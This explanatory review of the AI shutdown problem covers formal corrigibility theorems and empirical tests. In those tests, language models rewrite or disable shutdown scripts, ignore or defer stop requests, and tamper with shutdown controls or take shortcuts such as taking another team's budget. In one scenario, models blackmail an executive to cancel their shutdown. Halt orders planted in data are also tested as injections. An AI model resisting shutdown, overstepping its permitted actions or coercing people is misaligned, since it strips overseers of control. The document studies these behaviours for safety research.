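If $B$ is 10 and every loss of caution is a full point, the weights 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. Waiting instead of acting raises the deference score by 2, which adds 86 to the total. At worst, it also lowers truthfulness by 2, caution by 1 and the task score by 20, which subtracts 44 + 21 + 20 = 85, so waiting always scores higher than acting.

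These weights can be small because the task score is bounded, and because deference and truthfulness depend on the assistant's own actions. The assistant either waits or doesn't, so the designer doesn't need a weight large enough to offset a tiny probability.

Theorem 1 states that with such weights, every optimal policy in a single round waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, has no avoidable impact and, within those limits, does the task as well as it can. The theorem assumes that waiting is always possible, and its proof also requires that a truthful message with no impact be available. Such an assistant asks for approval for everything it does, so its usefulness depends on somebody being there to answer.

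Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good result either. In Nayebi's example, the assistant's action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1. If the human approves everything, the assistant defers perfectly and still does harm every time. To show that the human benefits, Nayebi assumes that the human shuts the assistant down whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown isn't harmful on average.

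Theorem 2 allows for errors in what the assistant has learned and in its planning. The probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most a constant times the total error. The constant is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. With the weights above, it is 7/3, so a total error of 0.03 gives a bound of 7%. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't help if the error comes from the scores, because the error also grows tenfold.

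A weighted sum is still a single number, and Nayebi's Proposition 1 is about agents that maximise a single reward. His positive results avoid the problem partly because the assistant in them has no action that overwrites its rewards.

### Many rounds

The guarantee is much weaker when the assistant acts repeatedly and adds up its scores. It might then act without approval once if doing so would secure better scores in later rounds. Theorem 3 rules this out by requiring the margins between the objectives to exceed the most that all later rounds could contribute:

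$$\Delta_j > \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5).$$

$\Delta_j$ stands for each of three margins, and the one for caution, $\Delta_3$, is $|c_{min}|\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$.

Nayebi writes that designers can meet this condition if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/3, when every loss of caution is a full point. In fact, $\gamma$ must be below 1/9, because the first four weights are all at least $\alpha_4$, which makes the right-hand side more than $8\alpha_4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, while $\Delta_3$ is less than $\alpha_4$. The assistant must therefore value the next round at less than a ninth of the present one. Thomas and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. For discount factors too high to meet the condition, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but doesn't prove that the guarantee would still hold.

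A low discount factor loosens the theorem's bound on the probability of failure, because an assistant that hardly values the fifth round can behave terribly in it and still have a nearly optimal plan overall. The bound grows quickly with the number of rounds, and with $\gamma = 0.05$ it is multiplied by 168,421 over five rounds. Unless the errors are extremely small, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

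The theorem's condition for benefiting people is even stricter. The assistant's worst expected task score in any round must be at least $B$, the highest possible score. Even if the assistant always scores $B$, the permitted error is zero.

The theorem covers successors by assuming that any agent the assistant creates inherits the same objectives. Nayebi also considers hacked agents, and proves that no program can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever misbehave. He recommends checking a limited number of steps instead, which is feasible.

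### Small impacts and two kinds of slack

The weight on caution has the same problem as the penalty for breaking the switch. With $B = 10$ and $\alpha_5 = 1$, the weight must be above 20 if the smallest possible impact is 1, above 20,000 if it is 0.001, and above 20 million if it is one millionth. At a weight of 20 million, an error of one millionth in the assistant's estimate of its impact matters as much as the difference between the best and worst possible task results.

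Nayebi's published version suggests two ways to avoid this. One is to round impacts up to the next multiple of some step. With a step of 0.01, a weight just above 2,000 is enough, and the assistant chooses between impacts of 0.001 and 0.009 based on the task, because both count as 0.01. But an impact of one in a billion also counts as 0.01, so if an option with exactly zero impact exists, the assistant will prefer it to any option with a tiny impact, however useful. Rounding down would avoid this problem.

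The other approach is to ignore impacts up to a threshold $\tau$ and count only the excess. Just above the threshold, the excess can be arbitrarily small, so no finite weight gives caution strict priority there. This does little harm in practice. With a weight of 2,000 and a task range of 20, the assistant will never exceed the threshold by more than 0.01 if it has an option that stays within it.

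Small impacts can still add up, because the published version compares each action with doing nothing at that step. If $\tau$ is 0.01, an action that lowers by 0.009 the chance that the power supply is intact counts as harmless. A hundred such actions could reduce that chance from 1 to 0.1.

### Slack in a ranking

Strict rankings could also allow some slack. The robot might treat two routes as equally safe if their risks differ by no more than one in a million, and then choose the one that delivers more parcels.

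| Route | Chance of breaking the switch, per million | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1.0 | 8 |
| Usual | 1.6 | 9 |
| Fast | 2.2 | 10 |

When the robot compares the routes in pairs, it prefers the usual route to the quiet one and the fast route to the usual one. But the quiet and fast routes differ by 1.2 per million, so it prefers the quiet route to the fast one. These preferences are circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller driving between Memphis, New York and Chicago.

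The robot could instead accept any route whose risk is within one in a million of the safest available route's. It then chooses the usual route. If the quiet route closes, the usual route becomes the safest, and the fast route becomes acceptable too. Losing a safe option leads the robot to take more risk. This rule also violates Option Set Independence, which all three of Thornley's theorems assume, and it may give the robot a reason to close the quiet route itself.

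A fixed threshold avoids both problems. If the robot ignores any risk up to three in a million, it takes the fast route whether or not the quiet one is open. But if a storm raises every route's risk above the threshold, a strict ranking again makes the robot choose the safest route, even if that route lowers the risk by only one in a billion and the robot delivers nothing by taking it.

The designer can avoid this by setting a finite penalty for risk above the threshold. If the penalty is two million times the excess probability, an excess of one in a billion lowers the robot's score by only 0.002 of a parcel, so it keeps delivering in the storm. Safety no longer has absolute priority, but if the task's value always lies between 0 and 10, the robot will never exceed the threshold by more than five in a million when a route within the threshold is available.

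## How language models respond to shutdown requests

The delivery robot's designer could write a number for shutdown directly into its utility function, but nobody does this for a language model. Developers train the model, and whoever deploys it gives it a task and some rules in ordinary text. The nearest equivalent to a huge penalty on ignoring the off switch is a prompt instruction to put shutdown before everything else, and the model might not follow it.

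Shutdown tests on language models measure behaviour, so they can't directly confirm the threshold theorems, which start from a known utility function. A model that resists might be protecting its task, as Omohundro's chess robot would, but it might also have misread its instructions or doubted that the request came from its operator. Compliance doesn't show that a model is neutral about shutdown, because the model may just be following the latest instruction.

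### A shutdown warning in the middle of a task

The best-known test comes from Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies whether people can keep control of AI systems. Thorstad describes the test in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems, for instance by rewriting the script.

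OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when given no instruction about it. When the user's prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt added that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

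That last wording states a lexicographic priority in English. It worked far better than the milder versions, but some resistance remained, and an agent that really had that priority would never have resisted.

Thorstad isn't surprised that models kept going when they had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also regards most of the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs with an instruction to allow shutdown, but three leading models resisted in about 90% of the runs without that instruction.

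*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reports that most models in the experiment resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions. Developers usually intend a model to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, concludes that an instruction, however firmly worded, is only one more consideration for the model to weigh.

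According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), o3 rewrote or disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 early runs without an instruction to comply, and in 7 of 100 with one. Palisade has since run a similar test with a physical robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown also made resistance less common in that test, but didn't eliminate it in simulated trials.

### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

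Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought the models might simply have been confused about what the user wanted. They rebuilt the test with a stricter standard, counting a model as compliant only if its next action was to run the shutdown command. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 7% of runs with no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the prompt told it to allow shutdown.

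The researchers then told the models explicitly that shutdown took precedence over every other instruction and that they should allow it by continuing to run the command. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting.

They attribute the failures to conflicting orders, because the user had told the model to solve the problems and to allow shutdown without saying which took priority. Gemini's written reasoning supports this explanation. In 89% of the failures that remained after the simpler instruction, it included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown request arrived only after they had submitted their answers.

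A member of Schlatter's team replied that the team had never attributed the resistance to a survival drive, and that Nanda agreed that much of it came from something like a drive to complete the task. The two sides still disagreed about how much the clearer wording proves. In Palisade's own tests, giving shutdown top priority didn't end resistance in every model. The team member also pointed out that anyone who tries enough prompts can find one that removes a particular behaviour. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work in other settings.

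Resisting shutdown in order to finish a task would be close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. That motive would also fit the models' perfect compliance after the last answer, when they had no work left to protect. The results count against survival fetishism, which would have given the models a reason to resist even after finishing, whatever the prompt said, at least if they believed the shutdown was real.

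Nanda thinks it matters a great deal that the goal came from the prompt, because an operator who can set a goal there can also add a constraint and give it priority. Critics answer that nearly any task gives a model some reason to avoid shutdown and to take many other unwanted actions, and that operators can't forbid all of these actions one by one. Soares and colleagues objected to lists of penalties on similar grounds. The maths test can't settle this, since it involves one task and one kind of interference.

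### Shutdown requests during ordinary coding work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, covered far more situations by turning recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests. (Thornley, who proposed training agents to be neutral about shutdown, is one of the researchers.) They took 50 items from each of three collections:

- SWE-bench Verified, which consists of problems reported in real software projects.
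- Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of tasks on a computer's command line.
- SWE-chat, which consists of sessions that developers recorded while working with a coding agent.

The researchers cut each of the 150 recordings at ten points, inserted one of six shutdown requests, and asked a model to respond as if it had done the work so far. Some requests were simple instructions to stop, while others mentioned an emergency, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget. With seven models, this came to 7 × 150 × 10 × 6 = 63,000 tests.

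The model could terminate, defer the shutdown, reject it, or first check a cryptographic signature to confirm the request came from its trusted operator. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of the SWE-bench tests, 3.6% of the Terminal-Bench tests and 1.4% of the SWE-chat tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3% of tests in all three settings. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed in 11.7% of the Terminal-Bench tests and in 18.2% of the SWE-chat tests where the request was simply to stop.

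Models openly deferred or rejected the shutdown in only 17% of the SWE-bench failures and 29% of the Terminal-Bench failures. In most of the others, they ignored the request and proposed the next command for the task, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most of the failures.

A second model then read the failures and assigned each one a stated reason:

| Stated reason (% of failures) | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
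|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Accepts the request but chooses "defer" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

Unfinished work contributes to models' resistance to shutdown. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but deferred the shutdown because it had completed its fix and not yet submitted it. In another, it responded to the budget warning by hurrying to apply its fix before the budget ran out. Requests saying that the task had been cancelled produced the lowest failure rate in all three settings, as one would expect if models resist in order to finish. However, in Biyani and colleagues' runs of the two benchmarks without signature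 checks, models failed least often when the request came from a human overseer.

Many other failures, especially on Terminal-Bench, occurred because models wrongly doubted that the shutdown request was authorized. Most of the responses expressing suspicion there came from Qwen, which rarely used the signature check that could have shown whether a request was genuine. Qwen's failure rate there fell from 21.6% near the start of the recordings to 2.9% near the end, largely because it found fewer requests suspicious. On SWE-bench, the failure rate across all models rose from 0.3% to 1.2%, and models claimed more often towards the end that their work was nearly finished.

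Some models confirmed the signature and still carried on, which doubts about authority can't excuse. This happened in 25.1% of the SWE-bench failures (about 0.2% of all tests), 11.4% of the Terminal-Bench failures (about 0.4%) and 60.8% of the SWE-chat failures (about 0.9%). The SWE-chat figures may overstate resistance, because almost a fifth of the failures there came from models that agreed to stop but chose "defer".

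The table provides little evidence about self-preservation. None of the questions used to sort the reasons covered whether the model wanted to keep running for its own sake, so such a response would probably have ended up under "other". A stated reason may also differ from the real cause, and about half of the SWE-bench failures had no stated reason.

These tests resemble real use more closely than a maths quiz with an unexpected shutdown script. Two other language models, acting as judges, gave the SWE-chat tests and genuine deployment transcripts about the same likelihood of being evaluations. They recognised the tests built from the two benchmarks as evaluations much more easily. But the researchers blocked every task command and recorded only the model's response to the request, so choosing "terminate" didn't switch anything off.

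### Stopping for the wrong person

A model that stops whenever it reads a shutdown request would score perfectly on genuine requests, but anyone who could put text in front of it could switch it off. Biyani and colleagues tested this by planting requests in the data that models read during Terminal-Bench tasks, such as spreadsheets and code files. The correct response was to keep working. Each model met 32 planted requests, and none of these runs included a signature check:

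| Model | Ignored genuine requests, with signature checks | Ignored genuine requests, without signature checks | Stopped on planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
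| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

The three models that most often ignored genuine requests without signature checks also rarely stopped for planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the lowest failure rates on genuine requests, but it stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. A test with only genuine requests would have made Gemini look safer than it is and hidden the benefit of Qwen's suspicion.

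Signature checks seem to help models comply with genuine requests. Without them, the failure rate rose for six of the seven models on each benchmark. But Biyani and colleagues also removed all mention of a trusted operator and the reminder that the model could verify the request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signature. Perhaps some models complied more often because their instructions had prepared them for shutdown requests. The planted requests also used only one of the six wordings, and 32 runs per model is a small sample.

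*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) took the opposite approach to this kind of request. It inserted an order to halt into the output of a command that the agent had just run on a server, and counted it as a failure if the agent carried on. An agent that ignores orders in its data passes the test with planted requests but fails this one. Unless the agent can check where a request came from, no single response to such text is right in both cases.

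His experiments also show that a model can notice a request without obeying it. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were told to halt partway through a routine server health check. They acknowledged the order in all 20 runs where it arrived as a message in the conversation, but never mentioned it when it was in the command output. They didn't stop in any of the 40 runs, and ran about two and a half more commands on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order was in the command output.

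GPT-4o-mini behaved very differently when a notice at login, before it had started work, said that the server was closed to AI agents. It withdrew in all 20 runs. This suggests that having begun a task makes a model less willing to stop, though a login notice is also easier to see than a line at the end of command output.

### Raising the stakes

A model that placed enormous value on its own survival should resist shutdown more when it means something worse than an interruption. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this by telling models that shutdown would wipe them and that a newer model would replace them. Gemini 2.5 Pro again complied in all 1,000 runs when the clear instruction to allow shutdown was still in place, and o3 and o4-mini complied too. Thorstad treats this message as clarifying the request, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda meant it as a threat that should provoke any survival instinct.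 The models may not have believed the message.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied the stakes across seven realistic office tasks. In one task, the agent had to submit its analyses before the company retired the virtual machine it was working on. In another, it had to save a training run before a cost control ended it. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In these two tasks, the shortcut was to tamper with the shutdown controls. The other tasks offered shortcuts such as taking another team's budget.

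Across ten models and 1,680 runs, agents took the shortcut 5.1% of the time. The circumstances made a large difference:

| Change to the task | Effect on the shortcut rate |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official procedure | +15.7 percentage points |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Describing the task as critical | 0.0 |
| Adding existential language to a critical task | −0.5 |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

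Agents responded to what the shortcut would achieve and hardly at all to dramatic language about the stakes. This is some evidence that their behaviour depends on incentives, as the theory assumes. In 74 of the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed as shortcuts towards the task, the agent tried the official procedure first. But the language about stakes wasn't consistently about the model's own survival, and most of the tasks didn't involve shutting anything down.

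GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took it in 16.7% of runs, even though it nearly always stopped when asked to in the coding tests. Obeying a direct request to stop is evidently different from respecting controls that block a task, so a developer who tested only the first would learn little about the second.

The strongest apparent evidence for self-preservation comes from an experiment in which Lynch and colleagues gave models access to a fictional company's emails. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one variant, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and said that the replacement system had the same aims as the old one. Most models still resorted to blackmail, which is hard to explain as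 an attempt to finish a task.

Other explanations are possible, however. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that models sometimes appealed to their value to the company, and that the scenario let them protect the goal only through harmful action. A model might have treated the scenario as a problem to solve, or as fiction. The review rates the overall evidence for self-preservation as positive but weak.

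Training can produce a model that argues for its own continuation. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. When the model later worked as a university help-desk assistant, a user repeatedly asked it for a short incident note. It used the note to recommend keeping itself available, citing the experience it had built up. A judge gave this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, though the model neither refused nor deceived anyone. Because the researchers trained the model to value its continuation, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

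### Resistance before the request

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that obeys every shutdown request but tries to prevent people from making one, like the robot with a shutdown penalty of −1,000, would get a perfect score in their tests. They insert the request themselves, so the agent cannot influence whether it arrives. They also tested only goals given in the model's instructions, and a model that had acquired a goal in training might behave differently.

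The maths test does warn the model, so the model can interfere with the script before the shutdown. But the test has no operator whom the model could reassure, mislead or distract. So none of these tests measures how much a model would give up to keep people from wanting to switch it off.

An operator can also stop an agent without relying on its cooperation. A language model only produces text, and an ordinary program carries out the commands in it. Munirathinam had that program end the session as soon as an order to halt appeared. This stopped the agent in all 120 runs across six models, whereas the models stopped on their own in 28 of 120 runs on the same task. The program is certain to work once the order arrives, but it can't stop an agent that is running somewhere else or make an operator send the order.
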